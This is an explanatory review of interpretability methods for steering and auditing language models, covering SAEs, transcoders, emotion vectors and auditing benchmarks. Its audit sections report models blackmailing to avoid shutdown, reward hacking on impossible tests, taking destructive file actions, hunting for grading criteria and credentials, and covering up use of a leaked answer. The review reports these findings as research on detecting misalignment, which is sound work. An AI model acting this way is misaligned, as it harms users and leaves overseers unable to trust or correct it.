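A May 2026 note from Anthropic's interpretability team examines why features with similar labels can have different effects. When a model answered "What is the color of grass?", two cross-layer transcoder features for green fired on the same token, in nearby middle layers. Both fired most strongly on code that mentioned green, and both directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one had no effect on the answer, but suppressing the other changed it from "Green" to "Red".

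The two green features differed in which later features they influenced. The researchers ranked each feature's outgoing connections, using Ameisen and colleagues' correction for how often two features fire together. The first green feature led mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. The second led to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green".

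This suggested that the first feature should affect the model's answer when asked for the hex value of green. The model normally answered 00FF00, but when the researchers suppressed the first feature, it answered 0000FF, the code for blue. The feature could therefore steer the model, but it affected a narrower set of answers than its most activating texts suggested.

To test the idea more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to have this effect, and scored it by

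$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

so that 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the activating texts, Opus did little better than chance. Adding the downstream connections lowered the score from 0.457 to 0.381, a modest improvement equivalent to moving the correct feature's average rank in a group of four from about 2.4 to about 2.1. Ten groups is a small sample, and the team presents the work as preliminary.

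The researchers applied the same method to a safety test. Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that learns it will be shut down and could prevent this by blackmailing the person responsible. The model normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it. The others led to features for discussing it. Turning up the first feature made the model blackmail the person, while turning up the others had no effect.

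The "green" and "desperation" cases show that individual transcoder features can steer a model, but not how reliably they do so. No one seems to have benchmarked transcoder steering on the scale of AxBench yet, so it is unclear whether a typical transcoder feature steers better or worse than an SAE feature or a difference-in-means vector.

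## Using autoencoders and transcoders to explain and improve steering vectors

One way to explain a steering vector is to pass it through an SAE for the same layer and list the features that activate. For example, if a vector for flattery contained a feature for exclamation marks, a researcher would know to remove that feature.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why such a list is misleading. One reason is that feature values can't be negative. Suppose an SAE has two features, one along each axis, and no biases. The steering vector $(-1, 2)$ lowers the first feature and raises the second. The ReLU turns the $-1$ into zero, so the SAE reconstructs the vector as $(0, 2)$ and the list leaves out the first feature.

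Steering vectors often contain negative values because each vector is the difference between two averages. Mayne and colleagues built a steering vector in Gemma 2 2B for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Of the SAE features that fired on the contrasting prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts.

A negative value can also make an unrelated feature look active. If the SAE has a third feature with the direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the vector $(-1, 0)$ has a dot product of 0.8 with it. The SAE then shows the third feature as active, although the vector only lowers the first. In the corrigibility vector, feature 3517 appeared active although it rarely fired on either set of prompts. Its direction was nearly opposite to that of feature 14004 (a cosine similarity of $-0.82$), which fired strongly on the negative prompts.

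The SAE's biases cause a different problem. Real activations contain components that hardly change from text to text, and an SAE learns biases that offset them. Subtracting two average activations to get a steering vector removes these components, but the SAE still adds its biases. Suppose every activation has about $-10$ in its first coordinate and the SAE has learned a bias of $+10$ for the first feature. The vector $(-1, 2)$ then gives that feature a value of 9, although the vector points away from the feature's direction. Multiplying the vector by five, which makes it about as long as a real activation, still gives a value of 5.

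Mayne and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by encoding a vector of zeros. The strongest feature had a value of 89, and the same feature was strongest in the corrigibility vector, at 95. The second-strongest feature was also the same for both, so the features listed for the corrigibility vector mostly reflected the SAE's biases.

### Early experiments with anger and weddings

Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind had already run into some of these difficulties with GPT-2 XL in 2024. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, they started from a published steering vector for anger, the activations on "Anger" minus those on "Calm". The SAE feature that fired most strongly on "Anger" was clearly about anger, and they tried adding its direction alone. For the same damage to the model's predictions, this direction produced angry words more often than the full vector did,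 but they had to add it at just over 30 times the feature's value on the original prompt.

A vector for weddings, made by subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly", was harder to improve. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the features that looked relevant on the positive prompt, such as those for "weddings" and "constantly", the vector steered much worse than the original. It improved drastically when they added a few features that fired on the negative prompt, which a direct decomposition would set to zero.

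The researchers also found features that fired on the spaces they had added to pad the two prompts to the same length. Projecting two of these features' directions out of the original vector improved its steering. The SAE had helped them find a flaw in the examples, which they could correct without replacing the vector with a reconstruction.

### Subtracting after encoding

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the texts' activations first and subtracting afterwards. The SAE then receives only real activations, and the differences can be negative. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses this order to control the language that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write in:

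1. Encode the activations from texts in the target language and from texts in 20 others.
2. Average each feature's value over each group, and subtract to get a difference $w_i$ for every feature.
3. To steer, encode the current activation, add $\alpha w_i$ to each feature, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error.

As with clamping, the third step simplifies to

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

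which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. That vector is also closely related to the plain difference in means $v$. Each activation is its reconstruction plus an error, so

$$\sum_i w_i\, d_i = v - (\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-})$$

where $\bar{e}^{+}$ and $\bar{e}^{-}$ are the average reconstruction errors in the two groups. The method therefore steers with the difference in means, minus whatever part of it the SAE can't rebuild. Its clear advantage over the plain version is that the vector comes with a signed list of features. It could steer better only if the missing part was harmful.

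The experiments don't settle whether it was, because they compare SAEs with one another and not with plain steering. In one test, the prompt asked for an English sentence to be translated into one language while the vector pushed the output towards another. At layer 14 of Gemma, the output was in the intended language 54% of the time with SAEs trained on 21 languages, 52% with SAEs trained on English alone, and 45% with Gemma Scope. With Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama, the output was almost never in the intended language. The researchers used one fixed steering strength per model, so some of these gaps may come from differences in the size of the SAEs' feature values.

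They also propose a way to choose the layer before steering. At each layer, they compute how strongly the difference-in-means vectors for different languages correlate, and pick the layers where a single shared pattern accounts for half of the variation. This doesn't require an SAE. For Gemma, the method selected layers 14 and 23. Steering worked well at layer 14, but at layer 23 steering with the multilingual SAEs produced the intended language only 24% of the time.

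### Removing irrelevant features

After encoding the examples as features, a researcher can drop the features that seem unrelated to the concept. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this step, which Conmy and Nanda had done by hand with the space features. The automated method encodes positive and negative examples, ranks the features by how much their average values differ between the two sets, and keeps the top $k$. It sets the others to zero, rebuilds the activations with the reconstruction error added back, and computes a difference in means or a linear probe from the result.

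They tested six concepts on Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, with 50 prompts for each. The success rate is the increase in the share of replies that show the target behaviour. The table shows the average over the six concepts.

| Vector | All features | $k$ = 1,000 | $k$ = 2,000 | $k$ = 5,000 | $k$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
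| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report that filtering generally helps, but they compare the best $k$ for each concept with a single unfiltered vector. With the same $k$ for every concept, the difference in means gained at most about four points, or two prompts out of 50, and the probe got worse on average. The gains follow no pattern as $k$ increases.

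A further test gives the idea somewhat more support. Amplifying the discarded features usually made steering worse. But that shows only that adding a lot of irrelevant material does harm, not that the original vectors contained enough of it to matter. Filtering seems to improve only slightly, at best, on plain difference in means, and the user has to choose another setting.

### Choosing a vector by its effects

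The methods so far use the SAE to describe the examples that go into a vector. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use it to measure what comes out. They generate text with and without a steering vector, run both sets of text through the unsteered model, and encode the activations with an SAE. The effect of the vector is the change in each feature's average value:

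$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

This can reveal effects that are hard to predict from a feature's label. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, which usually come next. Another feature fires on "say", and steering with it raised the activation of a feature for "hello".

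To get a vector with a chosen effect, Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 directions from a larger SAE. They scaled each direction so that it raised the model's loss by the same amount, and then fitted a linear map from a vector $x$ to its effects:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

Column $M_j$ is the direction that raises feature $j$ fastest according to this map. The offset $b$ contains the effects that steering tends to have whatever the direction, and $Mb$ is a direction that produces more of them. The targeted vector therefore follows the first and avoids the second:

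$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

They compared this vector with the difference in means and with the feature's own decoder direction. They steered Gemma 2 2B towards nine topics as it continued the words "I think", and a judge model scored each continuation for the topic and for coherence. At each method's best steering strength, the product of the two scores averaged 0.360 for the targeted vector, 0.217 for the difference in means and 0.129 for the decoder direction.

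This is a substantial gain over plain difference in means, unlike the filtering results. Part of the gain comes from one topic, London, where the targeted vector scored 0.538 and the difference in means only 0.048. Without London, the targeted vector averages 0.338 and the difference in means 0.238. The difference in means was slightly better for Christianity and about equal for conspiracies, and it sometimes did better on the 9-billion-parameter model.

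Building the map takes considerable extra work because it requires generated text for tens of thousands of vectors. Once the map exists, a researcher can target any feature in the SAE without collecting examples. The method cannot target a concept that has no feature of its own, and a concept that the SAE has split among several features may need more than one target. Chalnev and colleagues tested only models without chat training, on continuations of 32 tokens, so it is unclear how well the method works for instructions or longer replies.

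### Projecting a probe through the decoder

Another way to weight the features is to train a probe on them. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) did this for Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Yap wanted to control five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user.

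For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring it out or suppress it, encoded the activations at their last tokens, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probe learns a weight $w_i$ for every feature, and the decoder turns these weights into a steering vector:

$$v = \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

This formula is the same as the multilingual method's, except that it uses probe weights instead of average differences. Yap added the vector to the residual stream instead of changing features inside the SAE. The SAEs used TopK, so a small increase to an inactive feature inside the SAE would have had no effect.

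Yap then ran the model on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, it averaged about one request for help and 0.3 other tool calls per task. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, it averaged 0.12 requests for help and 2.1 other calls. Adding the vector only while the model wrote its replies had no significant effect. Yap concludes that the model's processing of the prompt determines whether it asks or acts.

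The five vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.09, yet all of them mainly made the model ask the user for help less often. Yap therefore argues that the model has one axis of behaviour, from deferring to acting independently, rather than five separate traits. The angles are weak evidence that the vectors differ, because most of them came from different layers. The measure of autonomy is also flawed, because it counted a task as autonomous whenever the model didn't ask for help, even if the model did nothing. The persistence and risk vectors scored higher on this measure than the autonomy vector, but at most strengths they only suppressed tool use.

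The case for a shared axis is stronger for the other three vectors, which reduced requests for help and increased other tool calls. But even these had different effects on how the model acted. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, up from none, whereas with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

Yap's most careful comparison is between a tool-use probe and a risk probe, which used the same SAE at the same layer and each explained about 79% of the variance in their labels. The tool-use vector made the model use tools more, but the risk vector did not redirect its behaviour at any strength. Evidently, a probe can detect a concept well without providing a vector that steers the model, even when the activations are encoded with an SAE. AxBench found the same problem with ordinary probes.

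Yap did not test plain difference-in-means vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that the SAE improved steering. The SAE does make the autonomy vector easier to analyze, because 48 of the 16,384 features account for half of the vector's squared length. But Yap did not examine what those features respond to.

### A steering vector as a node in a graph

A list of features describes what a vector contains, but not how later layers turn it into a change in the output. An attribution graph can show this if the steering vector is one of its nodes. Cheng and colleagues included the steering layer in their circuits for refusal, but the other nodes were whole attention heads and MLP layers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) instead used SAE and transcoder features, which a person can interpret.

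The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as bread, at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". It answered yes in about 39% of trials with an added vector and in none without one. They wanted to know how a vector for bread could change the answer from "No" to "Yes".

Let $s$ be the steering strength, $A_f$ the activation of feature $f$, and $L$ the output to explain, such as the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". The effect that passes through the feature is a product of two sensitivities:

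$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f} \cdot \frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s}$$

A feature counts only if steering changes it *and* it changes the output. Suppose one unit of steering has these effects on three features at the same layer:

| Feature | Change in the feature | Effect of each unit on $L$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −3 | −1 | +3 |

Steering changes feature B the most, but feature B contributes nothing to the effect. Feature C accounts for three-quarters of the effect because it normally makes "No" more likely and steering suppresses it. Everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through the residual stream, so the contributions of the features at one layer, together with that of the SAE's reconstruction error, make up the whole effect.

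The two sensitivities change as steering gets stronger. Macar and colleagues therefore add up the products over the whole range from zero to the strength $S$ they used, and divide by the total change $\Delta L$:

$$\text{importance of } f = \frac{1}{\Delta L}\int_0^{S} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s}\, ds$$

The calculation for an edge between two features includes a third factor, which is how sensitive the later feature is to the earlier one. The resulting graph explains the change that steering causes, not the output of a single run.

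In the graph for bread, the vector acts on features for food and on more general ones at layer 37. Through many other features, these affect a transcoder feature at layer 45 that fires before negative answers and promotes "No". Its activation is highest without steering and falls as the vector gets stronger in either direction. Someone who measured sensitivity only at zero strength could easily miss such a feature.

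Other interventions support this part of the graph. When the researchers reset the 200 features that most promoted "No" to their unsteered values, the share of trials in which the model answered yes fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The earlier part of the graph involves far more features. To get a similar drop there, from 38.6% to 13.8%, they had to reset about 441,000 features that respond to the added vector. A graph with a few dozen nodes can therefore show where the effects converge, but only a small sample of the routes that lead there.

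A difference in means contains no information about these routes. The graph shows that vectors for unrelated concepts can produce the same answer because they act on different early features but suppress the same later ones.

### The distress circuit in Gemma 3 27B

The same approach works with neurons in place of learned features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski used it to study why Gemma 3 27B writes increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They ran 80 three-turn conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. The score was 5 or more for 10% of first replies and 62.5% of final ones.

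They then traced the neurons involved:

1. Average the layer-30 activations at the end of the 82 replies that scored 5 or more, and subtract the average for the 80 first replies.
2. Add this vector at every token of a short question, so that one run of the model replaces the long conversation.
3. Find four positions where the steered model's next token would be very unlikely without steering, and trace a neuron attribution graph from each.
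4. Collect the neurons in layers 30 to 45 that the steering vector affects directly, about 100 per position.
5. Show Claude Haiku each neuron's strongest texts and the words it promotes, and keep those that emotion would be likely to affect.

This left 41 neurons. One fires on apologies and promotes "sorry", and another promotes "guilt" and "mistake". To test them, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output weights by $-4$, which reverses its output and makes it four times as large. The average frustration score fell from 5.1 to 3.9, and the share of conversations scoring 5 or more fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, were unchanged to three decimal places.

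The 41 neurons therefore influence the behaviour, but the test doesn't show that the behaviour depends mainly on them. The researchers did not report making the same edit to the neurons Haiku rejected or to random ones. Haiku also chose neurons that looked emotional, so we should expect the final list to be easy to interpret. The vector may include more than distress, because most of the high-scoring replies came from later turns than the replies they were compared with.

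The graph improves on the plain difference in means by breaking one unlabelled direction into neurons for apology, guilt and similar things, which a researcher can inspect and edit separately. But it probably doesn't give better control. Shabalin and Piotrowski expect editing the neurons to be no more effective than removing the distress direction from the model's weights, which requires only the original vector.

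## What the methods have found in safety audits

An alignment audit is a search for harmful tendencies that a model's ordinary answers may not reveal. It is a harder test of these methods than a benchmark such as AxBench, which specifies the concept to look for. But in many published cases, the investigators already knew part of the answer, or a simpler method might have found it too.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

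Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built steering vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each word, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels the emotion. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion's vector is a difference in means, its own average minus the average over all the emotions. To remove patterns unrelated to emotion, the researchers also projected out the directions that accounted for half of the variation on neutral text.

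The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain. As the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous, the model's activations moved along the "afraid" vector and away from the "calm" one. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the current text, including a fictional character's, so they don't measure a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

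They then steered the model in two kinds of test. In one, it plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, it has to write code to pass tests that can't be passed honestly. One task requires a function that sums a list faster than Python can, but the test lists follow a regular pattern, so a formula that is wrong for other lists will pass. Passing tests this way is called reward hacking. The table gives results at a steering strength of 0.05 times the typical length of an activation.

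| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, increasing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to 70%. The blackmail results come from an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

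Someone reading the transcripts could see the cheating but might miss the influence of "desperate". On the list task, the model's written reasoning stayed composed when the researchers steered towards "desperate". When they steered away from "calm", the reasoning included words in capitals and an explicit question about whether to cheat.

The blackmail rate also leaves out some harmful behaviour. When steered strongly towards anger or away from calm, the model often told the whole company about the affair, which did not count as blackmail. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions do not always make it more likely.

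Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, but it also made the model more sycophantic, as did steering towards "happy" or "loving". Steering away from these emotions made the model harsher. When a user claimed to make paintings that predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely explained why coincidence was more likely, but the model steered towards "loving" called the paintings a gift.

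### Relaxed models and destructive actions

In its summary of the study *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors during training and use. A spike in the activation of the desperation or panic vectors could trigger closer scrutiny of the model's output.

Results from a later model show that such a monitor could miss a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, includes a study of destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut real sessions off just before the destructive step, then steered an earlier version of the model as it continued them.

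Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think in similar sessions, so a monitor for desperation would probably not have flagged those actions.

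This doesn't directly contradict the Sonnet results, which used a different model and a "calm" vector. The results may differ because blackmail takes planning, while a model can run a destructive command in one careless step, which deliberation tends to prevent. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, and negative ones push it to stop and think.

The researchers also used steering to check whether the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. When they subtracted vectors for awareness of being tested or monitored, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Subtracting vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or none. The ordinary test scores were therefore somewhat too favourable, and the researchers could not have found this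 from the model's answers alone.

### Watching a model's training with an SAE

Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor Mythos Preview's training. The researchers chose features for concepts they had listed in advance, such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged transcripts where a feature's peak activation was in the top 1%. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out harmless ones, and people read the most worrying groups.

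In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on. In another, it had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Both actions were visible in the transcripts, so a language model reading the text could probably have found them too.

Features were more useful for judging intent. In an internal coding session, the model wrote an overly broad database search that returned an answer it was not supposed to see. It used the answer, then reported a wider margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Its written reasoning already revealed the cover-up, but no worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it first saw the answer by accident.

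A feature's label can be a poor guide to what turning the feature up or down will do. In one case, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a running program's memory for credentials. Turning the feature down stopped the search, and the model used ordinary means instead. Turning it up also reduced the search, because the model refused to continue. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the fact that it is objectionable.

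In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, still took some reckless actions, and that its internal activity represented them as transgressive as it took them.

### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when finetuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated prompts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's middle layer, and narrowed the list in four steps:

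1. Run the model on 44 test prompts before and after finetuning, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. Steer the original model with each feature, and keep those that cause the most misalignment while at most 10% of replies are incoherent.
3. Steer the finetuned models away from the remaining features, and check that misalignment falls.
4. Read the texts that activate these features most.

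Ten features remained. The most powerful one fired on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona without rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others concerned sarcasm. The researchers propose that the model learns such characters from its pretraining text, and that finetuning on bad advice strengthens them because a villain is more likely to give bad advice. On this account, the model also takes on the villain's other habits.

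Later work supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering with single features. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler ways of finding directions. However, simply reading a model's written reasoning pointed to the same explanation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning after being rewarded for bad answers. Finetuning on about 120 examples of secure code, which doesn't require an SAE, almost eliminated the misalignment.

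The researchers also knew from the start what misbehaviour they wanted to explain. To see whether they needed this knowledge, they repeated the first step using only the finetuning data. The toxic feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most, so someone reading the list might well have noticed them. But the steering steps still required a test for the misbehaviour.

The toxic feature may also give an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the finetuning data was bad, whereas misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the models with 5% bad data passed the misalignment test, so the rise could have been either a warning or a false alarm. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks is a better example. It showed 0% misalignment on the same test, but the toxic feature was more active than before, and the model had become more deceptive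 on other tests.

### The auditing game

The best way to test whether a method can find something unknown is to have investigators use it without telling them what is hidden. Anthropic did this in a 2025 auditing game, where teams searched for an objective that other researchers had planted in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. The model first learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

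An investigator may easily notice chocolate in an omelette recipe. To win, they have to discover that the model added it because it is exploiting what it has learned about errors in reward models.

AI agents have since taken over the search, and in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) they uncovered hidden goals in test models. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win the game with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data left out the fictional study. The SAE may therefore have mainly helped agents search for incriminating documents. This is useful if investigators have the right data, but a real model's hidden motive may come from very little data or from no particular documents.

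### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same goal as an SAE but describes an activation in text instead of as a list of features. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer (AV), receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second copy, the reconstructor (AR), tries to recover $h$ from this text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions readable. They then use reinforcement learning to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$. The trained NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

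Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rerun of the auditing game in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the investigator and both the NLA and a new SAE were trained on generic data. Agents that could not see the audited model's training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

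Several choices may have favoured the NLA. It began as a copy of the audited model, so it contained some knowledge of the fictional study. The researchers trained it at a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model biases, and NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though they checked the new rules against their own judgements.

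A plain text search also did well when the agents could search the pretraining documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Adding an NLA didn't help them. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they mostly searched that data, and adding an NLA did improve their results.

NLAs have also helped researchers find the cause of a problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Checking the training data for prompts and answers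 in different languages would also have found the fault, but only if someone had thought to do it.

The main weakness of NLAs is that they invent details. When the model was writing a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Investigators can check such claims against the prompt, but not claims about what the model is planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific claims, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims did not fall during training.

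NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe. An SAE takes much less compute to run on whole training runs, but it can miss a concept it has no feature for. In one of Mythos Preview's training tasks, the model deleted a test file that its code had broken. At about 10% of tokens, the NLA's descriptions mentioned how a grader would react, while the SAE showed features for rule-breaking but none for a grader. Anthropic suspects the SAE was too small to have learned the concept.

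Descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than it said so. They indicated that the model thought it was being tested on 16% of tests for destructive coding and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These figures are useful mainly for comparison, because the researchers read descriptions for 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards might also work, though a deceptive model could lie.

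### Comparing audit tools on 56 models

The auditing game uses only one model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared sets of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one guess was right.

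| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, with varied prompts from another model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prompting tools did best, and steering towards honesty did worse than chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Interpretability tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly not to confess. On those models, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and a vector built from prompts that elicit confessions was one of the two best.

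Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence on their own often failed to help, because the agent rarely used them, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't use it to form a guess. The benchmark also didn't test what a skilled researcher could find by exploring freely, because the SAE tool listed features from 50 standard prompts.

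AuditBench did not include transcoders, and the other audits made little use of them. When Opus 4.6 reported the right answer instead of a calculator's wrong one, researchers used an attribution graph to show that the model had already computed the answer itself, but they built the graph from SAE features. The "desperation" features that affected blackmail in Claude Haiku 4.5 came from a transcoder, but the researchers had chosen to study that behaviour beforehand.
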